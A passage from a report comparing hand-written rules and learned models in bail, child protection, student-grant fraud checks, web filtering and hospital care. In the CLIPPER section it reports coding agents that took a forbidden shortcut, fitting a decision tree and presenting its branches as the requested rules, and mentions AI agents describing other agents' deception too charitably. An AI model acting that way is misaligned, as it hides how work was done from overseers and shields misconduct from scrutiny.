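Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would do best from a dataset's properties, such as its size and how unevenly the outcomes split. This worked when the task was to predict a number, but hardly at all for yes-or-no questions. Most decisions about benefits, bail and loans are yes-or-no questions, so an office has to try several methods and compare them. Some readable methods are slow to train. A program that searches for the smallest good decision tree took about 100 times as long as the standard program, and produced a much shorter tree with similar accuracy. Since the study capped the final training of each model at five minutes, the extra time should not matter to an office that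 updates its model once a year.

They also tested what happens when conditions change. For yes-or-no questions, they shifted the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two between training and testing. For numerical predictions, they held back a quarter of the range of outcomes. The best methods for predicting numbers stayed ahead, but decision trees and regressions with many squared and multiplied terms fell in the ranking. Readability alone therefore does not protect a model against change.

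### Rules that a language model writes

In October 2026, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, presented CLIPPER, a system in which a language model writes the rules. It builds a rule set by boosting:

1. Give every training case the same weight, and start with "no" as the default prediction.
2. Draw up to 100 cases, favouring those with high weights, and ask the language model for one rule that picks out a group of "yes" cases.
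3. Test the rule on all the training cases. Keep it if it does better than a further adjustment to the default, and otherwise adjust the default.
4. If the rule stays, lower the weight of the cases it got right, raise the weight of those it wrongly flagged, and return to step 2.

Each rule that survives counts for

½ × log(weight of the "yes" cases it covers / weight of the "no" cases it covers)

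with a tiny constant added above and below the line to avoid dividing by zero. In a test on customers who leave a phone company, the language model proposed "fibre-optic internet, monthly contract, payment by electronic check". The leavers whom this rule covered made up 20.4 percent of the total weight at that stage, and the customers who stayed made up 4.3 percent, so the rule counted for 0.76. The program then roughly halved the weight of the leavers it had caught and doubled the weight of the others it had flagged. To classify a new customer, a computer adds the values of all the rules that match to the default. The language model plays no part at that point.

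Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER, a conventional program from 1999 that uses the same loop but finds its rules by statistical search. The table gives the average percentage of errors on seven datasets, including ones on income, credit and reoffending, for different numbers of training cases.

| Who finds the rules | 100 cases | 250 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, can check draft rules against all cases | 24.8 | 23.2 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
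| Language model, sees the best single conditions | 25.1 | 23.2 | 21.7 | 21.6 |
| Language model, writes the whole set at once | 25.4 | 23.9 | 24.8 | 24.2 |
| Conventional search of all cases | 26.2 | 23.9 | 22.0 | 21.3 |

The language model has an advantage when there are few cases, because its training already included information about the subject. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of columns and categories with meaningless codes, the language model's error at 250 cases rose by an average of 1.1 percentage points across eight datasets. With 2,000 cases, the conventional program did slightly better.

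The method in the third row is closest to an official pasting some records into a chatbot and asking for a set of rules. It hardly improves with more data, and by 1,200 cases it makes the most errors of the four.

Some of these error rates make every method look better than it is. On the stroke data, many methods had an error rate of 4.9 percent, the same as a rule that predicts nobody will have a stroke.

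The gains were much larger on text. With 750 training examples from each of five collections of spam and reviews, CLIPPER's average error rate was 14.8 percent, compared with 26.0 percent for SLIPPER and 21.3 percent for the best of the other readable methods. The language model may have been trained on these collections, which had been public for years, and that could explain part of the lead. On a collection of economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the model's training ended, the error rates were 6.9 percent for CLIPPER and 8.4 percent for SLIPPER. Simple word searches may also work better on that task, so the smaller lead doesn't prove that the model had memorised the older collections.

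### Who is the author of such rules?

In CLIPPER, a language model suggests the criteria, and fitting to data determines which rules stay and how much each one counts. The result is a readable learned model that looks hand-written. The checklists of Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues are made in a similar way. One of them, for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis, gives one point each for a steep drop in lung function, lung function at or below 50 percent of the predicted level, lung function at or below 30 percent, and long courses of intravenous antibiotics. Two points mean high risk. Every item counts the same, but anyone at 30 percent or below gets two points from lung function alone, so the choice of items effectively gives very low lung function more weight.

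Kumar and colleagues note that "readable rules alone do not reveal how they were found." They gave the whole task to general coding agents, language models that can write and run programs. They asked for short if-then rules, intending the agents to work these out by examining the cases. In 10 of 24 runs, OpenAI's Sol model downloaded standard machine-learning software instead. In one of these runs, on credit data, it fitted a decision tree and copied out the branches as if-then rules, exactly the form the researchers had asked for. When the researchers explicitly banned the shortcut, Sol's average error rose from 20.7 to 22.9 percent.

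Logs of what the agents had downloaded revealed the shortcut. Other logs contain ideas that never reached the finished rules. For example, while looking for signs of a high income, the language model tested a rule that applied only to husbands, then proposed one about married people in executive jobs. An auditor who wants to know why the rules include a criterion would need the prompts, the data and the rejected drafts as well as the rules.

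Authorship is harder to assign if an office asks a chatbot for rules and supplies no data. No person chose the criteria, and no fitting procedure tested them against outcomes. The official who approves the rules is answerable for them but may be unable to explain why they include one criterion and not another. The rules would probably also fall outside the European Commission's exemption for rules defined only by people.

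### Where readability still costs accuracy

The loss of accuracy from requiring a readable model is clearest for images and language, where the leading systems are all large neural networks that nobody can read. Rudin and colleagues cite image networks that became more readable without losing accuracy. Rudin describes one type that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. To identify a sparrow, it might compare the bird's head, throat and feathers with those of known sparrows and add up the similarities. The developers built it by adding a readable last step to an ordinary network, and it was about as accurate as that network. But the layers that measure how alike two throats look remain opaque.

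For text, even CLIPPER's rules misjudged 25 percent of sentences from film reviews, where guessing would misjudge half. A current language model that reads the sentences itself would make far fewer errors, though Kumar and colleagues did not include one in their comparison. However, accuracy isn't always the deciding factor. Kumar and colleagues mention that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used simple text patterns to sort messages when it investigated a hacking incident in 2026. AI agents could have read the messages directly, but they tended to describe other agents' deceptive behaviour too charitably.

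On tabular data, how much accuracy a readable model loses depends on how short it has to be. Jung and colleagues' short scores matched an opaque model on bail but fell behind one on public datasets. Additive models can use many more features, which helps them keep up. Short models also tend to lose more accuracy as the amount of data grows. Billa and colleagues found that symbolic regression lost ground to other readable methods on larger datasets, probably because favoring short formulas made it miss finer patterns. On the large lending dataset that Blattner and colleagues used, a very simple model also predicted considerably worse than the full one.

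These benchmarks also rest on the assumption that people can follow the models described as readable. Billa and colleagues counted terms and branches because they saw no objective way to compare the readability of different kinds of model. They note that decision trees rated low on Kruschel and colleagues' criteria, although many people would consider a small tree the easiest model to follow. Kumar and colleagues counted rules. The median number of rules in a CLIPPER rule set ranged from 4.5 to 13.5, depending on the version and the amount of data, but one set had 74, and a single rule can contain several conditions. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can keep about seven items in mind at once, give or take two, so many of these rule sets may be too long to grasp as a whole.

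## Experiments on people who use rules and models

Benchmarks count errors as if a computer made every decision. In most courts and benefit offices, a person sees a score and then decides whether to follow it, so a tool can predict better than its users without changing their decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore ask three separate questions about such tools: how well they predict, whether they predict better than people do, and how decisions change once people see the predictions.

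An accurate tool can fail because staff ignore it, follow it even when they know something important that it leaves out (which psychologists call automation bias), or overrule it in the wrong cases. Suppose a tool gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 of 100 cases, and staff reverse 20 of its answers at random. They will reverse about 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, leaving 68 right decisions. Staff improve on the tool only if it was wrong in more than half of the cases they reverse.

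Readability ought to help with this, because someone who can follow a rule should be able to see when it doesn't fit the case.

### Apartment prices with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested that idea in four experiments on 3,800 people recruited online. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment. Participants estimated apartment prices in a New York neighbourhood with help from a linear formula.

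In the first experiment, some people got a formula with two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) and others got one with eight. Some could see the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each and, with one exception, the same predictions. Differences in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. Another group had no model.

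People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the opaque eight-feature version. All the groups with a model made better estimates than the group without one, but they would have done even better by copying the model's price.

The researchers also included an apartment that the formula got badly wrong. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a small one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one. People who could see the weights corrected the price less, on average, than people who could not, even though the weights showed the cause of the mistake.

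A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It came back in the fourth, where they saw the model's price first, but essentially disappeared when a message warned them that the combination of rooms was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the visible weights overwhelmed people and distracted them from the apartment. The explanatory charts in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment did not reliably help people either.

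The participants were not estate agents, and they used one kind of model on one task. A caseworker who applies the same short rule every day might stop noticing the weights and look at the claim. The visible weights did help the researchers, who used them to design the odd apartments because they could see how much the formula would overvalue extra bathrooms. Rudin and Caruana value readable models partly for the same reason. An office with a readable rule could look for combinations that the rule's writers never considered and have the software warn staff when one comes up. These experiments suggest that this would work better than relying on staff to notice the problem themselves.

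### The Public Safety Assessment in Dane County

The only randomised field trial of a risk score with a judge deciding real cases took place at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which rates a person's risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. The scores use nine factors, mostly from the person's criminal record, and age is the only demographic one. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the designers appear to have fitted a logistic regression to past cases and rounded the results to whole numbers, much as Jung and colleagues did for their bail score.

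A second step, called the Decision Making Framework, turns the three scores into a recommendation, taking into account local factors such as the county's resources and how much misbehaviour it is willing to risk. No dataset can show how much risk a county should accept, so people have to decide that. The judge therefore receives a recommendation based on a readable learned model and a hand-written rule applied to its scores.

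In the trial reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated scores for all of them. Staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only when the case number was even. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or criminal record.

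*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,891 people at their first hearing in the study period. The judge could require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court with no money down. The paper compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations, including those the judge never saw.

| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Without the printout | With the printout |
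|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases without the printout (659 of 943) and 75.5 percent with it (716 of 948). The rise of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is probably not due to chance. The judge required cash bail in 25 to 26 percent of cases in both groups, so the printout seems to have changed who had to pay but not how many people did.

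### Counting mistakes when outcomes are missing

Closer agreement is an improvement only if the recommendations are better than the decisions they replace. Ben-Michael and colleagues treated two kinds of decision as mistakes: giving a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Because of selective labels, the court's records don't show which decisions were mistakes of the second kind.

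The researchers can still compare the two groups because random assignment should give both about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, which is correct, or needless cash bail. Any increase in correct signature bonds therefore means an equal decrease in needless cash bail, so the researchers can measure the change in needless bail without knowing how much of it there was.

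The figures that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes show how this works. Without the printout, 211 of 943 people received a signature bond and committed a new crime, while 494 received one and did not. With the printout, 202 of 948 people received a signature bond and committed a new crime, while 503 received one and did not. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell by 1.1 percentage points. Correct signature bonds rose by 0.7 points, so needless cash bail fell by the same amount. Mistakes fell by 1.7 points in total, calculated from the unrounded figures.

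A difference this small could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error in a simple comparison of two groups this size is about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for differences between defendants, and found no significant change in mistakes for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. They call their estimates relatively precise, but a trial this size could still miss a benefit or harm of a few points.

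### Would the score have done better alone?

No court let the score decide by itself, so the researchers had to work out what would have happened if one had. In 943 cases, the judge had no printout. In 659 of these, the judge's decision matched the score's recommendation, so following the score would have led to the same mistakes. In 195, the judge accepted a signature bond where the recommendation was cash bail, and the researchers could see from the records how those people behaved. In the remaining 89, the judge required cash bail where the recommendation was a signature bond, so nobody knows what those people would have done on a signature bond.

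Because some outcomes were unseen, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated bounds on the result. They calculated it once with the assumptions about those outcomes that most favoured the score, and again with those that least favoured it. Apart from sampling error, the true result must lie between the two.

Suppose that 20 of the 195 people went on to commit a violent crime. The score would have been right about those 20 and wrong about the other 175, so it would have made 155 more mistakes than the judge. Even if none of the 89 people with unseen outcomes would have committed a violent crime, the score would still have made 66 more mistakes. The judge would therefore have done better whatever the missing outcomes were.

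If we count any new crime and suppose that 68 of the 195 committed one, the score is only 59 mistakes behind. Depending on the 89 unseen outcomes, it could be anywhere from 30 ahead to 148 behind, so the data can't show whether it makes more or fewer mistakes. The researchers' bounds are tighter because they also used outcomes from the other half of the trial to limit what the missing ones could be.

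In the real results, following the score alone would have led to needless cash bail for a larger share of people than the judge's decisions did, whichever of the three outcomes the researchers used. Total mistakes were clearly higher only for violent crime. The researchers also varied how much a needless cash bail counted compared with a signature bond for someone who got into trouble. The judge was clearly better once needless bail counted at least 1.63 times as much for missed court dates, or at least 0.35 times as much for violent crime. The score was not clearly better than the judge at any weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

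They also asked Llama 3, a language model, to decide each case from the facts that go into the score. It too would have required needless cash bail more often than the judge. Llama 3 is now old, and a current model might do better.

These results are all interim. The court assigned cases for 30 months, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, but the analysis covers only cases from the first 12 months, about 40 percent of the total. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

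### When officials overrule a recommendation

The judge in Dane County often disagreed with the score, apparently without making outcomes worse. But in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied were less accurate than the algorithm when they overruled it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. The study covered 62 judges, so that is only about six people, and there is little evidence on what they did differently. Still, the results suggest that an office should track each official's overrides and find out which ones help, because a single policy for everyone would either allow the poor overrides or block the good ones.

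In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac studied a tool that recommended which convicted people should avoid prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often departed from its recommendations. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool recommended, while Black defendants received longer ones. Always following the tool would have led to shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, with slightly more reoffending. That estimate is tentative because it assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. The tool's influence also declined over time, whereas growing over-reliance by judges would be expected to increase it.

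A recommendation can also influence judges separately from the risk score behind it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. One explanation that fits the results is that a recommendation makes a lenient decision easier to defend if the defendant commits a crime after release. Lenient recommendations also widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

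In a system like Dane County's, a hand-written table converts the learned score into a recommendation. An office could therefore change many decisions by rewriting only the table and keeping the score. Staff may still treat people with the same score differently, even if the new table gives the same advice for all of them.

### Child protection

Two trials in child protection had better results. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the trial randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to two groups and gave the teams access to a risk score for only one of them.

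The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the chance that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. It came from a regression that selected its predictors from several hundred candidates, mostly about the family's past contact with child protection. The county and the designers published the list of candidates but agreed not to disclose which ones the model used, so it was partly secret despite its simple form. The social workers knew what kind of information went into a score but got no explanation of why a particular child's score was high or low.

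The researchers measured harm with hospital records, which the model had not used. They combined six kinds of visit, such as those for injuries and substance exposure, into one index. With the score available, the index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though the evidence for that result is weaker (p = 0.068).

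The teams investigated about as many families as before, and they investigated children with high scores no more often, so they did not get these results by following the score. The children they chose not to investigate went on to have fewer harm-related hospital visits, and investigators found injuries more often among the children they did visit. Words about family structure and changes over time became more common in the teams' notes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more time for the new allegation, which the score did not take into account. The benefits were concentrated in the complicated cases.

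The result is encouraging but fragile, because it depends partly on how the researchers combined the six kinds of visit. They chose the six kinds in advance, but not the way to combine them, and a plain count of the relevant visits gives a weaker result (p = 0.10). Harm fell more among Hispanic children, girls and children from poor families than among other children, but those differences could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant reduction in such gaps, but that finding came from a software error. Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. They had to simulate that comparison because the law did not allow an algorithm to decide by itself.

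In the other trial, supervisors in Northampton County received a score for some of 4,752 referrals. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo) found that children with the highest predicted risk then received more services and more foster placements, and that later reports of maltreatment fell. It found no sign of wider racial gaps. Both trials are evidence that a score can help, but they differ on how it helps, since these supervisors acted on high scores and the Colorado teams did not.

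### Why the Dane County trial and older comparisons disagree

In the older reviews and in Kleinberg and colleagues' bail simulations, formulas usually did at least as well as people, but in Dane County the judge did better than the score. Several differences between the studies help explain the contrast.

One possible explanation is that the judge had information the score didn't use. The score used only nine factors, while the judge had the police account and sometimes heard about the person's work and family. This can't be the whole explanation, since the experts in Grove's review usually had extra information too and gained little from it. But a sworn account of the arrest may be more useful than the interviews and questionnaires in many of those studies.

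The studies also made their comparisons differently. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that jailed the same number of people, so any advantage came from choosing them better. In Dane County, the recommendation was cash bail for 36 percent of the group without printouts, while the judge required it for 25 percent. A score with a stricter cut-off will produce more needless bail even if it ranks people by risk as well as the judge does. We therefore learn at least as much from the trial about the hand-written table as about the fitted points. The county could change the table without changing the points, which might change the result.

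The choice of outcome also matters. Only about 5 percent of the people in the study committed a new violent crime. If that is the only outcome counted, nearly every decision to require cash bail is a mistake, and a court that never required it would probably have made fewer mistakes than either the judge or the score. The more lenient decision-maker nearly always does better by that measure. Lin and colleagues had the same problem with COMPAS and violent crime.

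Finally, the trial took place in one court and, as Grimon and Mills point out, evaluated only one judge. If about one judge in ten overrules algorithms well, this judge may have been one of them.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the court studies as a whole that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. A review of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and others found that the odds of incarceration fell by about a third and the odds of reoffending by 15 percent, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Nearly all the good evidence comes from the United States and covers only a few tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say it can't show whether better tools would have larger effects.

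None of these trials gave some officials a hand-written rule and others a learned model, so none directly tests replacing one with the other. The Dane County figures give a rough idea of how much of the effect of such a change would reach real decisions. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases without the printout and 24.5 percent with it, so the printout reduced the rate of disagreement by less than a fifth. If benefits staff respond similarly, replacing the model behind their advice with a rule would change far fewer decisions than comparing the two on past records would suggest. That would limit both the damage from a bad rule and the benefit of a good one.

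## Audits of rules and models in use

Experiments like the one in Dane County are rare. Most evidence about rules and models in everyday use comes from audits, in which someone reviews an institution's records to see whom it flagged and how often it was right. Two well-documented audits come from the Netherlands, one of a hand-written rule and one of a readable learned model.

### How the student-grant profile worked

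Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, by about 2,000 euros a year according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Some students claimed the larger grant while still living at home. After a newspaper reported this in 2009, parliament gave new powers to DUO, the agency that pays the grants. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* explains that from December 2011 DUO could make unannounced home visits and fine students. It also no longer had to prove that a student lived with their parents, only to argue plausibly that the student did not live at the registered address.

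From 2012, DUO gave every student with the larger grant a risk score. Holstege and colleagues print the full formula:

score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points came from a table of 40 combinations of age and distance from the parents' address. The adjustment could add up to 30 points if DUO's and the municipality's records of the student's age differed in certain ways. A score of 60 or more meant high risk, and 80 or more meant very high risk. These examples leave out the adjustment:

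| Age and distance from parents | Points | Score in lowest vocational levels | Score at university |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, less than 1 km | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| 22, 2 to 5 km | 65 | 78 | 52 |
| 22, more than 50 km | 15 | 18 | 12 |

For the 22-year-old a few kilometres from home, the type of education alone decides whether the score is high.

Amnesty International reports that the developers relied on their "experiences" and "common sense". They assumed that younger students, students registered near their parents and students at lower educational levels were less likely to have actually left home. The assumption about education had little support. The education minister later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that DUO's internal investigation had found too weak a statistical link between type of education and misuse of the grant.

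Staff chose which students to visit by going down each region's list in order of score and applying a second set of criteria, with some discretion. They looked for students who were registered with relatives, lived far from their college or shared a small home with many people. They passed over students who lived alone, in student housing or in care institutions. Contractors then made the visits, or questioned neighbours if nobody answered the door, and DUO used their reports to decide whether the student had misused the grant. DutchNews' *Student finance group Duo did discriminate in fraud probes* (2024) reports that almost 27,000 students were visited between 2012 and 2023 and that DUO accused almost 10,000 of them.

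### Bias from the profile and from staff selection

In 2023 journalists asked 32 lawyers about the students they had defended against DUO, and 367 of the 376 students had a migration background. That was a strong warning sign of bias, but the lawyers' clients were not a random sample of the students DUO had checked. DUO then brought in Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that tests algorithms for bias, and the national statistics office supplied totals by origin for each stage of the process. The table shows the 2014 figures from Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). Students count as having a non-European background if they or a parent was born outside Europe.

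| Stage in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the larger grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Marked high risk by the profile | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected by staff and visited | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score, 6.2 times as likely to be on the list for a visit, and 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing wrong.

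We can estimate how much of the disparity came from the profile, because Algorithm Audit also counted the students staff selected from each risk group. If staff had picked at random within each group, about 32 percent of the selected students would have had a non-European background, or 38 percent if all the high-risk students had come from the very-high-risk category. The actual share was 63 percent. By this rough calculation, the profile accounts for between a quarter and two-fifths of the rise from 22 percent, and staff selection accounts for the rest. Even among students the profile marked as high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background as those of Dutch origin.

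Staff selection was also partly rule-based, since staff had written instructions to skip student housing and look for students living with relatives. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but it did not investigate how the bias in this step arose. The consultancy PwC examined the checks for the education ministry. Erasmus Magazine reports from PwC's findings that people at DUO knew by 2010 that staff mainly picked vocational students whose surnames did not sound Dutch.

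Education and distance from parents were the profile's proxies for a non-European background. In 2014, 63 percent of students at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13 percent at university. The share was above 40 percent among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11 percent among those more than 50 kilometres away. Students over 25 were also more likely to have a non-European background, and the profile gave them fewer points, but this did not cancel out the effect of the other two criteria.

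The same formula had a different effect in 2019, when students with a non-European background were only 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score. By then, new students in higher education no longer received the grant, so most recipients were in vocational education. More of the migrants also had parents whose address DUO did not know, and the profile gave these students a score of zero. Staff still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often. An auditor who checked only the profile's overall ratio that year would have found almost nothing wrong, although the children of non-European migrants were still over-represented in the top two categories.

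In the 2014 figures, about 60 percent of the visits to students with a non-European background ended in a finding of misuse, compared with about one in six visits to everyone else. Algorithm Audit attributes this group's large share of the findings mostly to excessive checking. Extra checking by itself increases the number of findings, but it would not normally increase the proportion of visits that lead to one.

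The higher proportion could mean that misuse was more common in this group, that staff chose better among these students, or that inspectors judged them more harshly. Algorithm Audit could not test the visits themselves. DUO needed little evidence to find misuse, and Erasmus Magazine reports that inspectors did not always allow for language barriers and cultural differences. Students who went to court won about a quarter of their cases. DUO's findings are therefore a weak measure of who misused the grant.

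### Why readability did not expose the problem

More than 350,000 students had received a score by the time the minister stopped use of the profile in June 2023. The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024 and later announced a 61 million euro compensation plan.

Amnesty International found that students and their lawyers struggled to challenge DUO's decisions because DUO disclosed so little about the rule it used to profile students. Some of the former students Amnesty interviewed learned only years later that their type of education had counted against them.

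DUO's staff could read the formula, but it contains nothing about where students of different origins live or what they study. The national statistics had that information, but nobody at DUO had asked for it. Participants in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment had the same difficulty with women's colleges.

DUO also had no routine that required it to review the profile. Amnesty International lists credible warnings from employees, lawyers and others between 2010 and 2023 that DUO did not properly investigate. To fit a learned model, DUO would have had to collect data on outcomes, and its developers might have discovered that education predicted little. DUO had some suitable data from random samples of students it checked in 2014 and 2017, but it kept using the profile.

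Once auditors had the statistics, the rule was simple enough for them to trace the disparity to education and distance and to show that age partly offset it. This would have been much harder with Rotterdam's model of 500 decision trees.

Holstege and colleagues tested whether an office could find such a problem without data on origin. Their program groups people with similar characteristics into clusters and looks for one that the rule flags unusually often. In the 2014 data it found a cluster of 35,042 students, mostly in vocational education and living near their parents. Half of them had a high-risk score, compared with 3 and 19 percent in the other two clusters. National statistics suggested that about 41 percent of the heavily flagged cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10 and 17 percent in the others. The program could be useful for complex models, but this formula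 was so short that anyone could have worked out which students would score highest. Somebody would still have had to ask who those students were.

DUO may not be unusual. Holstege and colleagues quote the chair of the Dutch data protection authority warning that discriminatory rules of this kind were "around every corner" in government agencies. This is a regulator's impression, and nobody has counted such rules.

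### Random checks

The minister replaced the profile with random selection rather than a better rule or a model. Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm* quotes his order that DUO check students "only by means of a random sample", with no other criteria. Random selection gives every student the same chance of a visit, so no criterion can act as a proxy.

In the invented city from the start of the report, 500 of 10,000 claims have a real problem. Suppose these problems are equally common among migrants and others.

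| How the city picks 1,000 claims | Problems found | Migrants wrongly checked | Others wrongly checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its original score | 200 | 320 of 2,000 (16%) | 480 of 8,000 (6%) |
| At random | 50 | 190 of 2,000 (9.5%) | 760 of 8,000 (9.5%) |

Random checks close the gap between the groups and spare 130 migrants a needless investigation. They also add 280 needless investigations of other people, and the city finds only a quarter as many problems. To find 200 problems through random checks, the city would have to check 4,000 claims, 3,800 of which would be in order.

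The loss in detection is smaller when the score is barely better than chance. DUO did not evaluate its profile for years, so it could not say how much it would lose.

Random checks also produce outcomes for a representative group of people, which solves the problem of selective labels. But the sample has to be large, and Algorithm Audit found DUO's random samples too small to compare misuse between groups. If 6 percent of students with a non-European background and 4 percent of the rest misused the grant, DUO would need about 6,000 random visits for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than twice as many visits as it made to the whole 2014 population. Even then, the results would depend on inspectors treating everyone alike once inside.

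Another way to treat people equally is to check everyone. Amsterdam's welfare department visited the home of every applicant until 2007, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). No applicant was singled out, but officials entered the homes of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

In 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination recommended that the government stop profiling people from data and either check at random or check everyone. The commission argued that these methods are easier to explain and reduce the risk of expensive compensation later, according to Cursor's *State Commission*. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, is nevertheless developing a new selection system. The education minister says independent reviewers will examine the system before DUO uses it.

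### A word list that filtered the web

Hand-written rules also help determine what data learned models are trained on. Google researchers built C4, a large collection of web text for training a language model, by filtering a public archive of web pages. One filter deleted every page that contained any word on a list of about 400 obscene or offensive terms, whatever the context. Employees of the image company Shutterstock had compiled the list to keep such words out of search suggestions, and anyone could read it online.

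In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) took 100,000 pages that the filter had removed and grouped them by vocabulary. Only 31 percent of the pages fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

Dodge and colleagues also estimated the dialect of each page with a statistical model. They found that the filter had removed about 42 percent of the pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6 percent of those in White-aligned English. The filter was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay, lesbian or bisexual people. When the researchers read samples of 50 removed pages, 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

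Readers could not learn any of this from the published list, because it shows the words but not the pages that contain them. The finished collection also lacked the deleted pages, so the researchers had to rebuild it without the filter to study them.

The dialect figures are estimates from a model that was developed on tweets and may misjudge ordinary web pages. Dodge and colleagues measured what the filter deleted, but they did not measure how the deletions changed the language models trained on C4, and they did not run a learned filter on the same pages. A learned filter could use context, but if people had labelled its training examples, it could also learn their prejudices about dialect.

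### When people choose the wrong target

American hospitals use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score, with data on nearly 50,000 patients at a large hospital. The model did not use race as an input. A computer had set its weights, but people had chosen its target, the patient's future health costs.

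The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 percent. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. This happened because the model scored patients by predicted cost, and unequal care meant that Black patients cost about 1,800 dollars a year less than equally sick white patients. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing the accuracy of those predictions would not have exposed the problem.

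To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The researchers then trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14 percent of those in the top 3 percent of scores when the target was cost, and 27 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the developer, the researchers also tried a target that combined health and cost. This reduced the bias by 84 percent, measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score.

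A hand-written rule that gave points for past spending would have created much the same disparity, and it would have had no target to change. With the learned model, the developers could correct the target and have the computer recalculate every weight. The new target is also imperfect, because a condition is recorded only if the patient gets to see a doctor.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

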